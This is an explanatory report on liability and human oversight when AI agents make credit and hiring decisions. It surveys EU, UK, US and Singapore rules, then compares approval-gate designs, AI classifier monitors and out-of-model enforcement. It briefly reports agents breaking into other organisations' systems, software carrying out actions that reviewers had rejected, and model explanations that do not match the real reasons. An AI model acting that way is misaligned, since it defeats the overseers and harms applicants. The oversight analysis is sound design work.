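In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, do not require lenders to involve a person in a credit decision at any stage. A lender that refuses a consumer's completed application generally has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

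Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must also relate to the factors the lender actually scored or considered. If a lender first scores applications and then examines those that pass, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed.

In the case of the applicant with the missing shift allowance, the agent found a short credit history and an income too low for the instalments, and the income finding decided the matter. If the language model writes a letter that mentions only the credit history, because this is a common reason for refusal, the lender has broken the rule. The same is true whether the agent sent the letter alone or an officer signed it after 90 seconds or an hour on the file, so adding a token reviewer does not help the lender comply.

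An accurate letter would give insufficient income as the reason. The applicant knows what she earns, so she can see that something is wrong. The duty to give reasons can expose an error that a reviewer missed, but it gives her no right to have a person correct it. She can write to the lender or apply again, perhaps to the same agent.

To comply, the lender needs to know why its agent refused. A language model can afterwards give a plausible explanation that does not match what determined the result, so it would be unwise to let the agent write the reasons freely. The lender could have ordinary code record which condition failed, such as the affordability check, and allow the letter to cite only recorded conditions. This works if the agent has to apply fixed conditions, but if it weighs everything together in one piece of text, the lender may have no reliable record of the principal reason.

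Regulation B also covers counteroffers, which a check on refusal letters would miss. If the agent offers a smaller loan and the applicant does not accept it, the lender must still send a notice of adverse action within 90 days, unless it already gave the reasons with the offer. A request for a guarantor might also count as a counteroffer, in which case an applicant who gives up at that point could learn why the lender did not approve the original request.

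When a refusal is based on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the bureau, disclose the score it used, and tell the applicant that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it. In SCHUFA, by contrast, the bureau's score could itself be the decision. The applicant can dispute errors in the report, and the bureau must then investigate. But it checks only its own data, so it would not discover that the lender's agent had misread a payslip.

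Federal law has no equivalent duty to give specific reasons in hiring. A recruiter that ranks CVs with its own model generally does not have to explain a rejection to the applicant. If it uses a background report from a consumer reporting agency, however, it must give the applicant a copy before rejecting them based on that report.

### Singapore: checkpoints for actions

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Unlike the British and American rules, the framework is written specifically for agents. Compliance is voluntary, though companies remain responsible under existing law for what their agents do. Singapore's data protection statute contains no general right to human review of an automated decision.

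The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's access to tools and data in advance, allocate responsibility among the people and companies involved, and define checkpoints at which the agent needs human approval. It suggests checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour, and actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending messages or making payments. Users can also set their own limits, such as a maximum amount for purchases.

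For the lender, this works differently from a rule about decisions. The refusal letter would need approval both because the decision is high-stakes and because the lender cannot take the message back. A query to a bureau that the agent has never used before could trigger a checkpoint as unusual behaviour, long before there is any decision to review. However, a routine request for a guarantor might pass without approval, even if most applicants give up when they receive it, unless the lender itself identified the request as high-stakes.

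The framework also warns about automation bias and recommends training reviewers and auditing whether their oversight works. It imposes no legal duties, so a company gains no exemption by appointing a token reviewer, and a refused applicant cannot rely on the framework to demand a review.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What triggers it | Who bears the duty | What counts as human involvement | With an agent in between |
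|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Controller | Real influence on each decision before it takes effect (ICO draft) | The controller stays responsible; reading only the agent's summary is probably not enough |
| California, from January 2027 for this part | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human in a significant decision | Business | Understanding the output, analysing it with other information, and authority to change the decision | The reviewer probably needs the source documents as well as the draft |
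| Colorado, due from January 2027 | Technology that materially influences a consequential decision | Mainly the company using the technology | Review after an adverse outcome, where commercially reasonable, by someone who can change it | The duties apply even if a person signs |
| US federal credit law | Refusal of credit or another adverse action | Lender | None required | The reasons must be accurate, whoever or whatever decided |
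| Singapore's framework | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions by an agent | Organisations that deploy agents, voluntarily | Approval at defined checkpoints | Written for agents, but not enforceable by applicants |

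## Who is liable when the chain of systems wrongs someone?

In the EU, an applicant wrongly refused credit usually has the best chance of compensation from the lender or the credit bureau, but mostly only if one of them broke data protection law. A new EU directive makes AI developers liable for defective products without proof of fault, but it does not cover purely financial loss, the main harm from a wrongful refusal. In the United States, job applicants are asking a federal court to hold the vendor of a screening tool liable as the agent of the employers that used it.

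### Fines and compensation

When a regulator fines a lender, the applicant may receive nothing, but a court can award her compensation without a regulator's involvement. GDPR fines for infringing people's rights can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act sets a maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent for most breaches by providers and deployers of high-risk systems.

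The AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority but gives them no right to damages. The roles of provider and deployer therefore determine whom an authority can fine, not who must compensate the applicant. A breach of the Act could still support a claim under national law. In Germany, for example, someone who breaks a statute meant to protect others can owe them compensation even for purely financial loss. It is an open question whether this rule covers the Act's oversight duties.

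### One refusal with two causes

Suppose an applicant should score 600 on the bureau's scale, which has a maximum of 700. The bureau has recorded a stranger's unpaid phone bill in her file, so its model returns 540. The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 55 per cent of the maximum. Its agent wrongly uses 1,000 as the maximum, calculates 54 per cent and refuses her. She borrows elsewhere and pays €900 more in interest.

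Neither mistake alone would have led to her rejection. On the correct scale, the reported score of 540 is 77 per cent of the maximum, which would have passed. On the wrong scale, her true score of 600 would still have passed with 60 per cent. The bureau, which reported the wrong score, and the lender, which used the wrong scale, can each argue that she would have been approved without the other's mistake. Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened without the mistake, and by that test both mistakes caused it.

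She might also sue the vendor that sold the agent and the company that made its language model. But a mistaken refusal is not unlawful in itself, because nobody has a general right to a loan. She has to find a rule that one of these companies broke.

### What Article 82 of the GDPR covers

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles anyone who suffers damage from an infringement of the regulation to compensation from the controller or processor responsible. A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf. The damage can be non-material, such as distress, or financial, so the €900 can count.

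The wrong phone bill is a promising basis for a claim because the GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate. The lender may also have infringed the GDPR if it had no valid exception for a fully automated decision or ignored a request for human review. If it ignored a request, the applicant would also have to show that a review would probably have led to approval.

The CJEU has made it easier to claim for distress, within limits. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), a man sought €1,000 because Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to predict his political leanings. The court held that an infringement alone does not justify compensation, but that national courts cannot require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank had disclosed a job applicant's salary negotiations to a third party, and the court accepted that fear or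 annoyance can be enough if the person proves it. Awards are meant to compensate, not punish, so a claim for annoyance alone is unlikely to bring much.

A controller can avoid liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. In *juris* (2024), a company had sent advertising to a lawyer despite his objections and said that someone under its authority had not followed instructions. The CJEU held that this was not a sufficient defence. A lender probably could not avoid liability just by saying that its loan officer should have noticed the agent's mistake.

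If several companies are responsible for damage from the same processing, Article 82 makes each of them liable for the whole amount. The one that pays can then recover the others' shares. It is debatable whether this applies to the bureau and the lender, because the bureau calculated the score and the lender's agent interpreted it in a separate step.

### Strict liability for software

Under strict liability, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) applies strict liability to software, including software that customers use over the internet. It treats providers under the AI Act as manufacturers. A company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer, so a lender that builds its own agent can be strictly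 liable. A lender that buys an agent can be strictly liable only if it substantially modifies it.

The directive lets an injured person claim the full amount from either the product's manufacturer or the manufacturer of a defective component in it. A digital service can be a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer controls the connection. A scoring service that the vendor built into the agent could meet this definition. The definition fits less well if the agent finds the service in an open directory, because a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible.

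According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so a vendor would not avoid liability by giving its agent more freedom. An agent that relies on an unsuitable service could be defective even if that service is not one of its components.

The manufacturer also remains fully liable to the injured person even if someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage. A vendor could therefore not reduce a claim by pointing out that the lender's reviewer approved the output.

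A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence, such as the agent's log, if necessary in an understandable form. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant does not disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, which can include a rule on keeping logs;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage;
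- the claimant would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect despite the disclosure, and shows that a defect is likely.

The court can also presume the causal link when a claimant's case is too difficult to prove. She can show this difficulty without explaining how an AI system works. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

### The gap for financial loss

None of this would help the applicant recover her €900. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data the person does not use for work. Purely economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own.

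The definition of a defect is a further obstacle. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, which the recitals distinguish from fitness for use. An agent that refuses creditworthy applicants works badly but is not obviously unsafe. An applicant would have a much simpler case if the lender's upload tool destroyed her family photographs than if a refusal led to a diagnosed depression. Diagnosed depression is a kind of damage the directive covers, but she would still have to persuade a court that a loan agent should protect her from it.

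The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set this date, one day earlier than the original. The 1985 directive continues to apply to earlier products. If an AI system changes substantially through continuous learning, it counts as a new product from that point, so an old scoring model could come under the new rules.

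Member States have until 9 December to put the directive into national law, and some will be late. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, and twelve other countries as having drafts. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) notes that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

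### What the applicant could claim from each company

| Company | Most promising claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | GDPR, Article 82, for the wrong debt in her file | The bureau will argue that the agent's misreading led to the refusal |
| Lender | GDPR, Article 82, if it broke the rules on automated decisions or accurate data | A mistaken refusal is not automatically an infringement |
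| Agent's vendor | National law on negligence | Many countries restrict claims for purely financial loss |
| Maker of the language model | National law on negligence | The same, and the vendor decided how to use the model |

The vendor is probably a processor if it runs the agent for the lender. Article 82 then makes the vendor liable only if it broke a GDPR duty specific to processors or acted outside the lender's lawful instructions. Misreading the scale probably meets neither condition, unless the lender had told the vendor which scale to use.

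The lender might still recover money from the vendor under their contract. The applicant has no such contract and may not know the vendor's name. She is likely to start with the lender, which sent her the refusal letter, and learn about the bureau's mistake when she asks for her data.

### What the withdrawn AI liability directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* describes the directive's main aim as helping people prove that an AI system caused them damage. The directive would also have covered damage to companies.

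The proposal would have given courts two main powers, to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and to presume a causal link between a company's fault and the AI system's output. For the presumption to apply, the claimant would generally have had to prove the fault and show that the output caused the damage, and it had to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output. The applicant might have proved that the lender ignored the vendor's instructions on score scales, and the court could then have presumed that this led to the miscalculated 54 per cent.

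The proposal would not have created a new right to compensation for financial loss, and national law would still have decided which losses counted. According to its recitals, it was also not meant for cases in which a person makes the decision after considering an AI system's advice, because the damage can then be traced to that person. A lender whose loan officer made the final decision could therefore have argued that the directive did not apply, even if the officer had spent only 90 seconds on the file.

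The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Euronews, 2025). Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that supporters blamed pressure from the technology industry. Axel Voss, the German MEP responsible for the file, warned of a "Wild West" approach to AI liability. In December 2025, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

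Supporters of a liability law may still oppose the old proposal. A July 2025 study for Parliament concluded that neither directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI and recommended a strict liability regime for it, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. The study also concluded that the original proposal was even worse than no legislation, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025).

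The debate returned this autumn after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in several incidents. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) lists Voss, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak among the MEPs who see gaps in the law. In a plenary debate on 22 October, Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act, while centre-right members said that Europe needed less regulation. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes van Sparrentak, who drew a comparison with an exploding phone charger, where everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay.

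The phone charger example supports the product liability directive, which already covers it, better than it supports a new law. A wrongful loan refusal causes no physical damage, so a new law would help this applicant only if it also covered financial loss, and that would expose companies to far more claims.

### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, the leading case concerns hiring. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, after applying without success for more than 100 jobs at employers that used its platform. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression. One of his rejections came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

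Mobley alleges that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability. His main theory is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. But US discrimination laws mainly apply to employers, and Workday was not the employer he had applied to.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected Derek Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers. But she allowed him to argue that Workday was the employers' agent. According to his complaint, employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday: rejecting some candidates and recommending others. She distinguished this from selling a spreadsheet that an employer then uses to sort applicants by its own criteria. She also dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

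The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley on this point. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to the court's wish to avoid loopholes in liability. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department in April 2025 to stop using the disparate impact theory. That order addresses government enforcement, and Mobley's private lawsuit has continued.

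On 16 May 2025, the court provisionally let him pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over who chose to join. More than 15,000 have joined. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not allow disparate impact claims by job applicants. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts share this view. The age claim remains in the case. Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that an order of 6 March changed little.

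A decision in June 2026 went further by rejecting Workday's argument that it could not be liable under California's employment discrimination law if its customers were not. The court reasoned that a company that performs hiring functions as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. Applicants outside California could rely on the state's law at this stage because they alleged that Workday developed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. The court dismissed a late claim about Asian American applicants and struck allegations about Workday's own hiring.

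On 10 November, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes, which it says would include millions of applicants, and asked the court to break up the age group. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says each employer chooses whether to enable the disputed features, and recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the group. Applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not.

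The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. So far, the court has ruled on what the plaintiffs may try to prove. It has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone or that it was the employers' agent.

Workday's argument about recruiters would be weaker if an AI agent called the screening model and sent the rejections itself, because no recruiter would be involved between the ranking and the rejection. But the model's vendor could then argue that the employer's agent, not the model, rejected the applicants. The outcome might depend on how closely the agent followed the ranking, much as a credit bureau's position after SCHUFA depends on how strongly lenders draw on its scores.

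### "Agent" in law and the defence that the AI did it

In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for someone else, called the principal. For example, a solicitor who signs a contract for a client is an agent. Software has no legal personality, so an AI agent is not an agent in this sense. In *Mobley*, the alleged agent is the company Workday, not its software. The case is also unusual because agency often makes a principal liable for what its agent does, but here it could make the agent liable as well.

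In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. After his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested to the tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found negligent misrepresentation, and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

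The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a customer who had relied on wrong information. It would therefore be more useful to a loan applicant who paid a deposit on a flat after a lender's agent wrongly told her she was approved than to one who was simply refused.

California has written a similar principle into statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that it "autonomously caused" the harm. The law covers the whole chain, from the maker of the model to the lender. It leaves other defences intact, so the lender could still argue that the bureau's wrong score contributed to the loss, or that the lender could not have foreseen the error. The law also doesn't create a claim, so the applicant must still find a rule that entitles her to compensation.

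A related Connecticut rule, in force since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, told a conference in September that agents are tools and that responsibility lies with whoever instructs them, much as British regulators hold deployers responsible (Hennis, 2026, *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*). Ferguson's approach works well when an agent does what someone told it to, but nobody told the lender's agent that the score scale ended at 1,000. The lender told it to assess the application, the vendor wrote its general instructions, and the model filled in the missing detail.

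### How contracts shift the loss

Companies along the chain can agree among themselves who bears a loss. An indemnity clause requires one company to reimburse another for claims. A liability cap limits what a company has to pay, often to the fees for the past year. Suppose the agent misreads the scores of 3,000 applicants, each loses €900, and the lender has to pay them all, a total of €2.7 million. If the vendor's liability is capped at a yearly fee of €120,000, the lender bears the remaining €2.58 million.

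Such clauses do not bind the applicant, who never signed them. The product liability directive also prohibits manufacturers from limiting their liability to injured people by contract. It does allow a manufacturer to waive, by contract, its right to seek reimbursement from a small software firm whose component it uses. Duane Morris's lawyers advise employers to check the warranties, indemnities and audit rights in their vendor contracts, which suggests that many have signed these contracts without knowing how far they are protected.

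Banks are also shifting losses to customers who use AI agents. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to accounts or acting on them. By late November, Citi and Bank of America had issued similar liability warnings, according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026).

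Under a clause in other banks' agreements, reproduced by the contract database Law Insider, if a customer shares login details with an outside service, that service "shall be your agent (not ours)". The customer is then responsible for the service's transactions and must indemnify the bank. The clause uses "agent" in the legal sense and was written for services that download account data, before AI agents became popular. It would fit an applicant's AI agent that logs in to fetch bank statements for a loan and makes a payment by mistake.

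Federal law limits these terms by capping a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, and consumers cannot waive that protection by contract. But the law generally does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the login details to the person who made it and has not told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The company behind an AI agent might count as that person. If so, the bank's terms would largely match the law, and the customer would have to seek the money from that company.

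### Does the reviewer become a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people in automated systems can instead protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, by taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Operators took this to mean the valve was shut, and early accounts blamed human error. Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company.

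A loan officer who sees only the agent's summary is in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island. The summary gives the applicant's score as 54 per cent of the maximum, and nothing on the screen shows that the agent used the wrong scale. If the lender later records the case as "reviewer error", it may discipline the officer and leave the agent unchanged, so the next officer will see the same kind of summary.

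The comparison is weaker for compensation. The applicant would normally claim from the lender, not the loan officer, and the law makes it hard for the lender to use an employee's mistake as a defence. The officer mainly risks their job and reputation. But a token reviewer can still protect the lender by making the refusal look like a human decision, which may remove a basis for the applicant's claim.

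The concept also does not fit every reviewer. An officer who had the bureau's scale on screen, enough time and the authority to approve the loan did have control, so it is fair to hold that officer partly responsible for carelessly approving the agent's draft. A reasonable test is whether the officer could have found the mistake with the information and time the lender provided. If not, whoever designed the review is at fault.

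Workday's defence raises the same issue between companies. Workday is right to point to the recruiters if they assessed the candidates. But if they saw only the people its software ranked highly, Workday is holding them responsible for rejecting applicants they never saw.

### Should the deployer pay, or the whole chain?

There is a good case for making the deployer pay. The applicant knows which lender refused her but may never learn who supplied the component systems. The lender chose the agent, profits from it, decides how much freedom it has and can insure against its mistakes. Unlike the applicant, it can also negotiate with the suppliers. The European Parliament's file *AI liability directive* records that in 2020 Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI.

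But another company can often fix a mistake more cheaply than the lender can. Suppose 200 lenders use the same agent, and its confusion about scales makes each of them pay five claims of €900 a year. Each lender loses €4,500, too little to justify an expensive investigation, but together they lose €900,000. If the vendor could correct the fault for €50,000, it should, but it has little financial reason to do so if only the lenders pay and their contracts cap its liability. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, so a fault in a widely used screening tool could affect far more applicants than any one employer would notice.

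Sharing liability also has drawbacks. A supplier may not be able to control how an agent uses its product, and a model maker that was liable for every loan decision might prohibit such uses or charge much more for them. If each company were liable only for its own share, the applicant would have to work out how much of her loss each of the four companies caused. In her case, the bureau and the lender would each blame the other, and proving their shares could cost more than €900.

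Joint and several liability, which the product liability directive already uses, avoids much of this problem. The applicant could claim the full amount from the lender, which would then recover part of it from the bureau or the vendor according to their faults. The lender, unlike the applicant, has the logs and contracts needed for that dispute. Vendors would have a reason to fix their products only if the law also stopped them from using contracts to reduce their share to almost nothing. Under the current rules, a lender with little bargaining power may have to pay for a fault it could neither see nor correct.

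## How are approval gates designed, and what does each design leave unreviewed?

An approval gate can catch a mistake only if the reviewer can see it when the agent stops. Loan officers who approve every tool call see each step but rarely the whole application, while those who check only refusals never see the loans that the agent should not have granted. The gate also has to block any action the reviewer rejects, and a 2026 audit found software that carried out rejected actions anyway.

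Suppose the lender's agent handles 1,000 applications a day, makes 12 tool calls for each and refuses 300 of them. Two of the day's decisions are wrong. The agent leaves a regular shift allowance out of one applicant's income, as in the earlier example, and refuses her a loan she could afford. It also overlooks a monthly payment of €350 on an existing loan in another applicant's bank statements, and grants him a loan he cannot repay. The volumes and review times here are illustrative.

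### Approval of every action

The agent proposes a call, such as a request for a credit score, and stops. A loan officer sees the tool's name and the data the agent would send, then approves or rejects the call. This happens 12 times per application. At 20 seconds each, 12,000 approvals a day take about 67 hours, the full working time of about nine officers.

The officer would see the agent send an income of €2,200 to the affordability model. That call looks fine without the payslip, and the officer has little time to read one in 20 seconds. The gate also shows only what the agent does, so no prompt appears if the agent fails to request another bank statement it needs. The officer doesn't see how the model weighs the evidence either, because that happens between calls.

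The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends this kind of control without requiring it. *Tools* (2026), a page of the protocol's specification, states that a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny tool calls, where an obligation would be marked "MUST". It also recommends that applications show users what a tool will receive. But the protocol doesn't prescribe how to involve the user, so an agent that never asks a person for approval can still conform to it.

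### Approval above a risk threshold

The lender can instead sort tool calls by how much harm they could do and whether they can be undone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends this as a remedy for "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" by reflex. Deny rules block some calls, allow rules let low-risk calls through, and everything else goes to a person. The lender might block transfers of personal data to unapproved bureaus, allow the agent to fetch payslips and run calculations, and have an officer approve guarantor requests and loans above €10,000.

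*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle tier, in which the agent goes ahead but notifies the user, who can undo the action. It puts sending an email in this tier. That is reasonable for an email requesting a missing document but not for one refusing an application, because the applicant may act on the refusal before anyone withdraws it.

Both of the day's errors can pass this gate without review. Reading a payslip and calculating a budget are typical low-risk actions because neither changes anything outside the agent, yet the loan decision depends on them. A lender that sorts calls only by their direct effects will therefore miss mistakes in the evidence. It would do better to consider how later steps use each result.

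The lender should also assign the risk levels itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests using labels that come with the tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but the Model Context Protocol requires applications to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The guide also suggests considering automatic approval for actions that users always approve. A long run of approvals may mean that an action is safe or that the reviewers have stopped reading.

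### Approval of a plan before it runs

With this design, the agent first writes down its plan: collect three months of payslips, query one bureau, run the affordability model, and offer a smaller loan if the instalments do not fit. The officer approves the plan and the agent carries it out. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets reviewers edit a proposed action as well as approve or reject it. Editing would also be useful for plans, because an officer could add a second bureau for an applicant who recently moved to the country.

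Reviewing a plan lets the officer spot omissions that are hard to see in single prompts, such as a missing check for existing debts. It cannot reveal either of the day's errors, because the officer approves the plan before the agent reads the documents. The plan also becomes out of date when the agent adapts to what it finds. If the agent decides to query another bureau because the payslip contradicts the bank statement, it should return to the officer with a revised plan.

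Most loan applications would produce nearly the same plan. The lender could approve one standard plan for all of them and review only departures from it, which would save time but give up much of the agent's flexibility.

### A hold on the final decision

In this design, the agent drafts a decision without interruption, and the decision stays pending until an officer releases it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) calls the technical part of this "write staging". The agent writes to a provisional record, so the officer can discard a wrong draft without changing the official record.

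Full review of 300 refusals a day, at six minutes each, takes 30 hours of officers' time. In six minutes an officer can open the payslip and has a fair chance of finding the missing allowance. Refusals reviewed this way are also not solely automated under the GDPR.

The man with the overlooked debt gets his loan without review, because the officers see only refusals. He is unlikely to complain until he misses a payment. The officers can turn refusals into approvals but not the reverse, and they will not notice if the agent becomes too generous. They also miss applicants who gave up when the agent asked for a guarantor. In the recruiter's variant, a hold on interview invitations would miss every rejected candidate.

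### Review of a sample afterwards

With sampling, the agent sends its letters immediately, and officers later review a random tenth of the day's files. Unlike a gate that holds only refusals for review, a sample can include loans granted and applications abandoned. Sampling doesn't delay anyone, but a correction may come too late to help the applicant.

A single error has a one in ten chance of appearing in the sample, but recurring faults are easier to find. If the agent overlooks existing loans in five files a day, the chance that a day's sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Over five days it is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 per cent. By then, 25 people have received the wrong decision, and an officer still has to recognise the mistake in the file.

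### Approval by a second AI system

In this design, another model checks each tool call or draft decision, approves the routine ones and refers the rest to a person. The best-documented example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people stopped paying close attention to these prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans have used a classifier by default since August.

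The classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. In Anthropic's own test, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands, far more than human testers did.

This result does not transfer directly to loans, because a wrongful refusal isn't dangerous in the same sense. No data is deleted, and the letter goes to the right address. To catch the missing allowance, the checking model would need the payslip and the lender's policy. If it reads only the agent's summary, it will see the same consistent figures that would satisfy a hurried officer.

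The rule for referring cases to a person matters as much as the checking model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists common triggers, including sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence. Low confidence is a weak trigger for this lender, because an agent may misread a payslip and still give the result a high confidence score.

Safin and Balta describe a public body that accepted this risk. Its agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible department. An expert originally had to confirm each one, but as accuracy improved, the designers limited expert review to low-confidence items. Staff who receive a misdirected document can notice and correct the mistake, whereas a refused loan applicant usually cannot tell that an agent misread her payslip.

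Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)* describes how a company can combine AI and human stages, for example by sending expenses above $5,000 to a manager after an AI check. If an AI stage rejects a request, the process ends there by default, so a lender that used this default for loan applications would send refusals that no person had seen. Microsoft recommends including human stages for financial transactions and personnel actions, which would cover both lending and hiring.

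### What the designs cost

The table also assumes that one call in ten exceeds the risk threshold, a plan takes a minute to review, officers sample a tenth of all files, and the checking model refers 50 drafts a day. Its last two columns show whether an officer could find the day's two errors.

| Design | Daily review | Hours | Wrongful refusal | Wrongful approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 12,000 calls, 20 seconds each | 67 | Figure visible, source usually not | Same |
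| Above a threshold | 1,200 calls, 20 seconds each | 7 | Usually unseen | Usually unseen |
| Plan | 1,000 plans, 1 minute each | 17 | Not yet made | Not yet made |
| Hold on refusals | 300 files, 6 minutes each | 30 | Visible | Unseen |
| Hold on all decisions | 1,000 files, 6 minutes each | 100 | Visible | Visible |
| Sample afterwards | 100 files, 6 minutes each | 10 | One chance in ten, after the letter | Same |
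| Second AI system | 50 files, 6 minutes each | 5 | Visible only if referred | Visible only if referred |

Requiring approval of every action uses reviewers' time poorly in this example. Each application gets four minutes of attention, but split across 12 separate checks. In the same 67 hours, reviewers could fully review all 300 refusals and 370 of the other 700 files. In 37 hours, the lender could hold every refusal for review and sample a tenth of the rest, which would give it at least some information about wrongful approvals.

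### Enforcement outside the model

Microsoft, introducing its open Agent Control Specification, calls instructions to an agent useful but not enforceable. The lender could tell the agent never to send a refusal without approval, but the model would receive that instruction in the same stream of text as user input, retrieved documents and tool results, some of which an attacker may control.

The specification moves the check into the software around the model. A company writes its policy once, and the software applies it at up to eight points in the agent's run, including just before a tool call. The policy can allow, deny or escalate the action, or issue a warning. The specification also provides for "fail-closed" handling, which generally means blocking an action if the check itself breaks down. The policy can evaluate only the information the surrounding software passes to it, so it cannot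 respond to a conflict between the payslip and the bank statement if the software leaves that conflict out.

A tool can also enforce a limit through its own validation, blocking forbidden requests whatever the model does. Safin and Balta call this "tool fencing." For example, the lender's letter service could send a rejection only if it has a valid approval. Similarly, Claude Code's deny rules apply even in the mode that skips permission prompts.

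These controls can guarantee that an officer has approved the letter, but not that the income figure is correct.

### One approval for one action

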